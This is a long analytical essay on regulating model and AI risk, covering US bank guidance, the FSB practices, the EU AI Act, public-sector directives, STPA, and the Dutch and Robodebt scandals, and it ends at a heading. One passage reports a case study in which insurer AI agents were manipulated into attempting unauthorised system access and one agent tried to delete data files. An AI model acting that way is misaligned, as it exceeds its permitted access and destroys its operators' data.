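SR 11-7 was the main US text on model risk for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including some that rely on expert judgement for their inputs | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic is out, and so are fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
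| What model risk is | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused models | Adverse financial consequences associated with models |
| Which banks | No size limit at first; the FDIC later spared most banks below $1 billion in assets | Chiefly banks above $30 billion, and smaller ones with unusually heavy exposure to model risk |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
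| How often to review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Legal force | Guidance, though many banks treated it as a requirement | Guidance, with an express promise of no criticism for non-compliance |
| Risk from models in aggregate | Banks should assess it | Banks should assess it, in nearly the same words |

The promise in the new letter changes less than it appears to. Neither text was law, and the regulators had already adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners should not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of models amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated the loan model now has to show that this endangers the bank or breaks some other rule. That is hard when the loans make up 0.1% of the bank's lending and the losses fall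 on applicants.

The word "financial" in the new definition of model risk supports the same reading. The letter's examples are losses, errors in a bank's accounts and flawed management decisions. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models the same day. That guidance had an appendix on compliance with other laws. Fair-lending statutes still apply to lenders, but the guidance on managing models now contains less about people who are refused credit because of a model.

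The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, so it can cover only part of a decision system. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and estimate their income, and feeds that estimate into its credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model that supplies one of its most important inputs. The regulators excluded these tools because the technology is new and changing fast, and they tell banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls the tools need. The OCC said that the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

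The regulators ask each bank to assess aggregate risk by looking at how its models depend on one another and whether they share data, assumptions or methods. If 37 of the bank's 400 models use the same bureau's files, the missing limits affect all 37 on the same day, although 37 separate reviews might each have called the risk small. An inventory that records data sources shows this shared dependence, but only within that bank. Five lenders that use the same bureau could all assess their aggregate risk properly and never learn that they refuse the same people.

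### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB's final text of October 2026 covers all kinds of financial institutions and AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the US regulators left out. The middle column summarizes each practice, following DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), and the right-hand column applies it to the lender.

| Practice | What the institution should do | At the lender |
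|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Keep AI use in line with its strategy and its appetite for risk, under senior leaders | The board decides whether to allow automatic refusals |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for what | The head of lending answers for the threshold |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to its existing risk processes and keep records of use | The loan model goes into the inventory |
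| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update controls and skills as AI changes | Validators learn to test language models before the bank buys one |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use before launch and throughout its life | Staff estimate what a mistaken refusal costs an applicant |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose systems by business need, technical fit and risk | The bank compares the model with a simpler scorecard |
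| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure | Software flags every file without a credit limit |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Understand how outputs arise, and add controls where it can't | Officers can tell an applicant which entry counted most |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor regularly | Analysts compare defaults with predictions each quarter |
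| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to risk, complexity and autonomy | An officer decides every unusual application |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for attacks aimed at AI | Testers try to fool the system with forged payslips |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside providers, including business continuity | The bank arranges access to a second bureau |

The first four practices apply to the whole organisation and the other eight to particular systems. All are voluntary. The FSB expects more from large institutions than from small firms, and more when a use is critical than when it is minor.

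The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person's permission. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason as people do and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. An FSB case study reported by DIGIT supports the change. When a large life insurer tested its agents, people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

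A lender can currently ignore all 12 of the FSB's practices without breaking any FSB rule, but voluntary practices can gain force indirectly if national supervisors start asking banks about them. The law firm Skadden thought this likely in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), its review of the June draft, and advised institutions to measure themselves against the list.

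### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further and put duties into statute. Its AI Act bans a few uses, leaves most AI alone, and places detailed requirements on a "high-risk" group. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and some systems that control access to public services among the high-risk uses. The legislators graded uses by the danger to people's health, safety and rights, so a loan model that a bank might rank near the bottom by portfolio size falls in the Act's most heavily regulated class of permitted uses.

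The provider has most of the duties. It must manage risk throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system. The system must be suitably accurate and secure, and the provider must give deployers instructions that include its limits. Before sale, the provider must assess the system against these requirements, declare that it conforms, and register it in an EU database. It must then monitor the system's performance after sale.

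The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months, monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helped make a decision about them and, if they ask, explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Public bodies, lenders that score individuals and insurers that price life or health cover must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

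A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both provider and deployer. One that buys a model can become its provider by putting its own name on it or modifying it substantially. This rule stops a deployer from rebuilding a product and then blaming the supplier, but it doesn't settle every case. If the bureau's missing limits spoil the bank's decisions, the bank can say that it followed the instructions, the model's provider can say that the inputs were wrong, and the bureau may argue that it only supplied data.

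Providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems generally carry out the pre-launch assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the loan model. National authorities check systems after launch, and for banks the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

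Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner after a death or a widespread breach. A serious incident is a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that notices one must tell the provider and the authority. The error that distorted 600 applicants' credit records would probably not count as a serious incident, even if the lender wrongly refused hundreds of them, unless the error mainly affected, say, one ethnic group.

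None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The rules for uses such as lending, recruitment and public benefits were due on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

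Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. These systems are exempt from those duties until their design changes significantly. A bank that launches its credit model in November 2027 therefore has a reason to leave it alone for years, because a thorough redesign would subject it to the Act's duties, even if the redesign made it safer.

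### Public agencies in Canada and the United States

A person who is refused a visa or a pension can't apply to a different office, as they could to a different bank. Canada's Treasury Board, which sets the rules for running the federal government, has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, whether they use machine learning or fixed rules. Including fixed rules matters because a badly written one can stop a claimant's payments just as a learned model can, though it would not count as a model under SR 26-2.

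Before launch, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels. At Level I the effects on people are small, brief and reversible, while at Level IV they are very large and permanent. From Level II upwards the department must have outside experts review the system, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval.

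A department can lower a system's risk level by reporting safeguards. A system that scores 55% of the maximum on the risk questions is at Level III, which starts just above 50%. If the department scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, it may take 15% off the risk score, which brings the system down to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible in principle, but here the department grades its own answers, and it can avoid a safeguard the directive would otherwise require by claiming to have others.

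In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, set rules for agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum has only one upper tier, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews, monitor results, train the operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. It should also consult the people who use the system or are affected by it.

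The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, until April 2026, and required them to stop using any high-impact system that failed to meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously hamper a critical operation, but must report the waiver to OMB. A senior official of the agency is therefore the first to judge whether its systems are safe enough. Canada also relies on departments to assess their own systems, but each assessment is published, so a journalist or claimant can dispute the answers.

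### Paperwork without safety

Critics object that such duties produce documents without changing the systems. A validation report can run to 200 pages without anyone asking the bureau about missing limits. Staff learn which wording satisfies an examiner, and developers learn to describe a model so that it gets a low rank. Large firms can absorb the expense more easily than small ones. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls this year's amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

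JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 show that a bank can have model review procedures and still fail to manage model risk. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded from London. It measured the risk of these trades with a formula run through spreadsheets, without machine learning. The bank's model reviewers approved the formula in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, and the trading unit's reported risk fell by about half. *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) found that one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The formula did not cause the trades, but it understated their risk. The reviewers had noticed that staff copied figures across by hand and had called the process error-prone, but they approved the model under pressure to finish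 quickly.

Supporters of model risk management can fairly answer that JPMorgan failed to follow SR 11-7. The guidance called above all for reviewers with the standing to change a model. JPMorgan's reviewers had an inventory entry, a procedure and a correct suspicion, but in practice they could not hold up the launch, and removing the duty to manage model risk would not have helped them.

The better reply is to judge institutions by whether the duties change what they do. A supervisor could ask how many models the validators have blocked or restricted in the past year. It could name a data source and check whether the bank can list, by the end of the day, every model that uses it. It could also plant 20 known faults in a test copy of the loan system and count how many the validators find. Finding 15 would be direct evidence that they can detect faults, which documents can't provide. These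 tests would cost little compared with employing the bank's 26 reviewers, and they would make the duties much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

There is little evidence on compliance, and what exists is discouraging. The FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, drew on its supervisory work for *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, but these examples can't show how many firms follow the good practice. For some other rules, compliance has been counted. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked what US federal agencies had done under two executive orders and a statute on AI, and could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing anything, although several of the requirements were to publish information.

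Employers did worse under a New York City law that has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. The researchers therefore could not tell a firm that ignored the law from one that was exempt.

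Enforcement also depends on who checks for compliance. The city department responsible for the law looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies for a report published in December 2025, they found at least 17 possible cases. These figures measure compliance with the rules, not whether the audits improved employers' decisions.

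## The view that safety depends on the whole organisation

An agency can validate its model, keep a complete inventory and still do great harm if staff have no time to check the model's output and nobody acts on complaints. Researchers in system safety, a field of engineering that developed around aircraft, missiles and other complex machines, therefore study the whole organisation. Much of their work builds on that of the engineer Nancy Leveson. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to machine learning in public services.

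The central claim of *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is that a system can seriously harm people even when no part of it breaks. They give the example of a US model that helped choose which patients would get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

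### Accidents as failures of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents are failures of control, in which the people and software in charge of a process did not keep it within safe limits, which Leveson calls constraints. On a passenger train, one constraint is that the train cannot move while a door is open. Investigators often explain an accident differently, as a chain of events that starts with one broken part or one careless person.

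A controller in this sense can be software, a caseworker, a manager or a parliament. Dobbe lists four conditions any controller must meet. A caseworker who decides on benefits, for example, has to know which outcomes to prevent, be able to change the decision, see what happens to the claimant, and understand both the benefits process and the model that advises her. If she never learns what happened to the families she cut off, she can't correct her mistakes, however conscientious she is.

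Leveson is also wary of reducing safety to a probability of failure, because analysts tend to leave out what they can't quantify. For example, a safety case can state that the model errs in 1 case in 1,000 but omit that the appeals office has lost half its staff.

### A hazard analysis for a benefits model

Leveson's method for finding such gaps before an accident is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Suppose an agency pays childcare benefit to 100,000 families, 2% of whom claim fraudulently. A model flags 5,000 claims a year, and one in ten of those is fraudulent, so it finds fraud five times as often as picking claims at random would. Real systems can have a similar hit rate. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of one Danish benefits model did not involve fraud. In the imaginary agency, software stops the payments on every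 flagged claim until an investigator looks at the file.

The analysts start with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. One loss might be that a family loses its home or falls into debt it can't repay, and another that public money goes to people who aren't entitled to it. Losses don't have to be physical, and *E-LENS* (2025) gives fairness and reputation as examples.

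Then they identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. "An eligible family goes more than ten working days without payment" is a hazard because some families have rent due within days and no savings to pay it. The agency controls how long it withholds the money, but not whether families have savings.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. Parliament sets the rules, the ministry sets a savings target, managers decide how many claims to flag, and investigators confirm or clear them. Information from cleared cases, appeals and complaints should go back up. Drawing the diagram may already expose a gap. For instance, managers may get a monthly figure for money recovered but none for eligible families cut off.

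The analysts check each instruction in the diagram for ways it could become an unsafe control action. For each unsafe action, they write a causal scenario explaining why it might happen and derive a constraint that would prevent it.

| Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agency stops payments to an eligible family | Staff treat the model's flag as proof | Nobody stops a payment without evidence about that claim |
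| Nobody restarts payments after an investigator clears a family | The case files and the payment software are not connected | Clearing a claim restarts payment the same day |
| The agency demands repayment before it has heard an appeal | The collections team has its own monthly target | No collection while an appeal is open |
| Payments stay stopped for three months | The model flags more claims than investigators can close | Payments resume after ten working days unless an investigator has found evidence |

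The scenario in the last row can happen without anyone making a mistake. Over a 50-week year, the model flags 100 claims a week and the investigators can close 80. By the end of the year, 1,000 families are in the queue, and a newly flagged family waits twelve and a half weeks. The average wait over the year is about six weeks. If the benefit is €200 a week, the agency withholds €5.4 million from 4,500 eligible families to protect €600,000 from fraud. Raising the model's hit rate from 10% to 15% would not shorten the queue.

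Dobbe repeats three of Leveson's design principles, which say that the people who operate such systems should have more than one way to reach a safe state, be able to act in small steps, and see errors while they are still reversible. The agency could write to a family before touching its money, then hold back part of the payment and give the family the number of someone who can restart it. If it paid everyone in full during investigations, it would risk up to €600,000 a year. STPA can't determine whether full payment is worth that risk, but the minister would at least know the amount.

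*From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used these methods where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, as with an aeroplane that could crash. A finance ministry and a claimants' group may disagree about which loss matters more. Dobbe accepts that the method can entrench the preferences of whoever draws the diagram, and wants the people at risk to have a say in the process.

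### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and later reclaims any surplus. In 2013 it began using a machine-learning model that compared new applications with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model added up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Software approved low-scoring applications. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who got no explanation of the score. The authority suspended those families' payments at once.

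Rules and people determined what happened next. The authority could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Some of the worst profiling involved no model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials searched their databases and investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

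In STPA's terms, the authority stopped payments too early, demanded too much and kept going too long, and no constraint stood in its way. Dobbe observes that nothing in the system represented the effect of a wrong accusation on a family's finances or health. Information about those effects did exist, and it reached people who could have acted:

- In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry signalled that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).
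- In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.
- In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that stopping the allowance of some 300 parents had been unlawful and that they deserved compensation. Two top officials later told the inquiry under oath that they had not known of the memo. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) relays evidence from two Dutch newsrooms that the finance ministry had discussed it in crisis talks.
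- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, which the government took for an isolated case.

The courts could have corrected the authority but upheld its all-or-nothing approach to repayment until October 2019. The inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the judiciary had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority separately found the tax authority's approach, including its use of algorithms, unlawful and discriminatory (Dutch News, 2024).

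Nobody knows exactly how many families the authority harmed. Dobbe, writing in early 2022, put the number at more than 26,000. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, by October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward, the government had recognised 44,000 parents as victims, and the budget for putting things right was approaching €12 billion. The 44,000 figure may be far too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites insiders who believe that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not be sure without reassessing every file. The state's liability may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti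 (2026) have raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

Dobbe writes that AI played "a central role" in the scandal, while Amnesty, which investigated the model in detail, calls it a small but important part. Amnesty's description fits the evidence better. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so we can't tell from it how many of the families the model selected. The model did make matters worse, because its citizenship factor put more foreign parents through a ruinous process and its unexplained scores gave officials little to check. But the repayment rules, the recovery target and the ignored memo would all have remained without it, whereas under fairer rules a mistaken flag would usually have meant some extra paperwork.

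### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't supply payslips or another explanation, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

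Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income while he claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging his income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to A$100, he appears to owe A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, even though he owes nothing.

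The software divided income into fortnightly amounts correctly every time. The scheme was at fault because it assumed that people earn evenly through the year, and did not require officials to have evidence about a particular fortnight before claiming a debt for it. Staff had previously been able to get payslips from employers, but under the scheme recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

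When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

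In 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that its income averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. It conceded the point in court in November 2019. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

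Robodebt shows how much harm a simple formula can do once an organisation automates it, which supports Canada's decision to include fixed rules in its directive. The case offers no evidence about training data or drift. A better model for choosing whom to check would have left the same false debts in place.

Both cases support the view that rules, targets and ignored warnings can matter more than the software. They are weaker evidence for STPA itself, because they are famous for having gone wrong, and an analyst who already knows what happened can easily identify the missing constraint. In Australia, the scheme went ahead even though lawyers had found the decisive flaw before launch, so a formal hazard analysis might well have been set aside too.

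### Twelve professionals in the Dutch public sector

In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk, Dobbe and colleagues (2024) studied how people who work with machine learning systems think about the risks. They interviewed 12 professionals from ten Dutch public organisations. Six were data scientists or managers at organisations that use machine learning, and six worked for organisations that supervise its use. They asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them. Two researchers then coded the transcripts, starting from Leveson's concepts and adding codes as new subjects came up.

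The answers fell into five groups: complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and complex systems. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one public body interpreted data differently from the body that had supplied it. The people involved discovered the misunderstanding only when they all met. Another interviewee knew of an organisation that was using a model despite its very low accuracy. Several criticised checklists, one because "people stop thinking". Others worried that once a system seems to work, managers replace experienced staff with cheaper people who can't tell when it is wrong.

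Delfos and colleagues also looked for basic ideas in system safety that the interviewees had not raised, and found four. The interviewees did not set out which accidents a system must prevent and under what constraints. They knew that organisational problems cause harm, but did not use that knowledge in designing systems. They said little about a full control structure from parliament down to the caseworker. They also did not mention that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, as managers under pressure to save money trim safeguards that seem unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong yet.

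The study usefully describes what worries practitioners, but it is a weak test of the theory. The coding began with Leveson's concepts, so it is unsurprising that the answers fit them well. The missing ideas may be missing because nobody asked about them. The study covered only 12 people from one country and didn't measure harm, so it can't show that organisations which follow Leveson's approach are safer. The researchers call it a first exploration and recommend testing her methods on individual systems.

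### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that good management could not prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system will eventually have a serious accident if it is both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that its parts interact in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

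Perrow saw no way to solve the problem by organising differently. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, and he doubted that one organisation could have both. Extra safety devices could increase the risk by adding interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict some other technologies.

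Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by pointing to organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. They studied US aircraft carriers, air-traffic control and a nuclear plant. On a carrier's deck, they found a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but during busy flying operations authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) describes a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in. The crew diverted aircraft to bases on land until the tool was found, and the next day the seaman's superiors commended him in a ceremony.

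Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of alarming near misses in an organisation that had every reason to be careful, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. In 2009, Leveson and three co-authors argued that Perrow was too pessimistic about what engineers can design out of a system, and that the Berkeley group had confused reliable performance with safety.

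Perrow's second property, tight coupling, is the more useful one for a bank or benefits agency, because the organisation can largely choose how tightly its system is coupled. An agency does not have to stop childcare benefit payments as soon as a model flags a claim. If it waits for an investigator, it loosens the coupling and gives people time to notice mistakes, so Perrow's pessimism applies less. Automated trading leaves much less room for such delays.

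The lessons of the aircraft carrier are harder to transfer, because a carrier's crew can see a crash and may die in one, whereas a benefits official never sees the eviction that follows a wrong decision. The families in most trouble may also be the least able to appeal. To be as alert as a carrier's crew, an agency would have to look for the harm, for instance by telephoning a random sample of people whose benefits it had stopped.

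### Cost and auditability

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly where lives are at stake. Suppose five people need 20 days each to analyse one system. Analysing all 400 of the bank's models would then take 40,000 working days, or 200 full-time analysts. Analysing only the 40 most important would take 20 analysts, in addition to the 26 reviewers the bank already employs for validation. That much work per system may be reasonable for a system whose decisions could lead to someone losing their home, but not for one that sorts office email.

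The difficulty of auditing is more serious. An inspector can rerun a model on test data, but two competent teams may draw different control structures for the same agency, and there is no pass-or-fail test for culture. Compulsory STPA could also turn into paperwork, as model validation can, and Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that risk management can become an end in itself.

The best answer is to audit the constraints instead of the diagrams. An inspector can count how many families went without payment for more than ten working days, or check how long the agency took to change its practice after losing an appeal. The inspector can also pick ten written warnings from staff and find out who replied and what changed. In both countries, an inspector making these checks could have raised the alarm years earlier, provided they did not report to the people who were ignoring the warnings.

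Critics can also object that making the whole organisation responsible means nobody is. Leveson holds that blame is the enemy of safety because frightened people hide mistakes, and one of the Dutch interviewees complained that those who try hardest to be transparent "will be punished most". But the Dutch scandal also shows the danger of too little accountability. The parliamentary inquiry found that no leading politician or official had taken responsibility for it. Dutch News' *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020) reports that the head of the tax office agreed to protect three senior employees from discipline if they co-operated with an internal inquiry.

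Dobbe's solution is a "just culture", in which an organisation decides in advance who will judge a mistake, by what procedure, and how the person who made it can appeal. This makes sense for a tired caseworker who misreads a score, but it should not protect a senior official who continues a scheme after receiving legal advice that it is unlawful.

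## The view that regulators must supervise systems collectively

A bank could write a sound safety case, validate all its models and act on its staff's warnings, and still refuse the same people as every other lender in the country. The bank could not discover this from its own records, because the harm depends on what the other lenders do. Some central bankers and computer scientists conclude that a public authority has to supervise the lenders' systems collectively, since no bank can inspect its rivals' models.

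Financial regulators already take this view of banks. A bank that sells bonds to raise cash in a crisis is being careful, but if every bank sells the same bonds at once, the price collapses and they are all weaker. Since the 2007–2009 financial crisis, central banks have therefore treated protecting the stability of the whole system as a separate job from supervising each bank. In the UK, this job belongs to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which now applies the same reasoning to AI.

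### The Bank of England's assessment

The committee's latest assessment, in the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact, and that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

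For example, imagine that savers with £2 billion at one bank have each given an agent permission to move their money if the bank looks weak. The bank keeps £1.5 billion in cash, which would be plenty if worried savers took a few weeks to act. One morning a bad headline appears, every agent starts a withdrawal within the hour, and the bank runs out of cash after paying three quarters of them. Each agent served its owner sensibly, and testing any one of them would have revealed nothing wrong. No saver has a reason to slow an agent down, because the slowest agents don't get the money.

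This warning is about the future, since the committee judges that the use of agents remains limited in systemically important functions, those whose failure could damage the whole financial system. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control.

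Trading looks similar. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that trading firms used their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding assistance, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms find it hard to predict what these systems will do and to validate them in fast-changing markets. The Bank thinks firms may rely on AI more directly if it starts to beat their older models in tests.

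The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The case for acting early is that safeguards are much easier to add before thousands of firms and savers depend on the agents.

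### Five lenders and 4,600 mistaken refusals

Credit models are already in wide use, and the risk of a common-cause failure does not depend on agents. In the earlier example of five lenders, each lender wrongly refuses 920 of the 9,200 sound applicants. If everyone applies to all five, that makes 4,600 mistaken refusals.

When the errors are unrelated, these refusals are spread over about 3,770 people, and all five lenders refuse only 1 sound applicant in 100,000. That rises to 1 in 10 when the models are identical. Identical models remove the protection that competition normally gives people against one lender's mistakes.

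This can happen even if the lenders' models aren't identical. Suppose a fifth of each lender's errors come from something all five share, such as a credit bureau that mishandles missing credit limits, and the rest are unrelated. The shared fault makes every lender refuse the same 2% of sound applicants, or 184 people. The unrelated errors add almost no one to the group that all five refuse.

| | Unrelated errors | One fifth shared | Identical models |
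|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refusals | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Sound applicants with at least one refusal | about 3,770 | about 3,310 | 920 |
| Sound applicants with five refusals | 0.09 on average | about 184 | 920 |

The number of people shut out therefore depends almost entirely on the shared errors, even when they are a small fraction of all errors. A sixth lender that used the same bureau would hardly help the 184. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where many algorithmic systems repeatedly give the same people bad outcomes. Here, one field in a bureau's file is enough to cause it.

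A regulator could test for this problem cheaply by sending the same 1,000 files, all from people known to have repaid a loan, to each of the five lenders and counting the people every lender refuses. It should expect none if the lenders' errors are unrelated, about 20 if all five share a fifth of their errors, and about 100 if their models are identical. The files would have to come from loans approved at random, because ordinary past borrowers have already passed a lender's checks. No single lender could run this test, since it requires decisions from all five.

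Firms can also share a fault when they use the same technology for different jobs. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study, published in November, that looked at credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. If one bank uses a provider's model to read payslips and another uses it to spot suspicious payments, a faulty update could affect both on the same day. The banks' validators would have little reason to share findings, because the two systems appear unrelated.

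### Two firms hiring in turn

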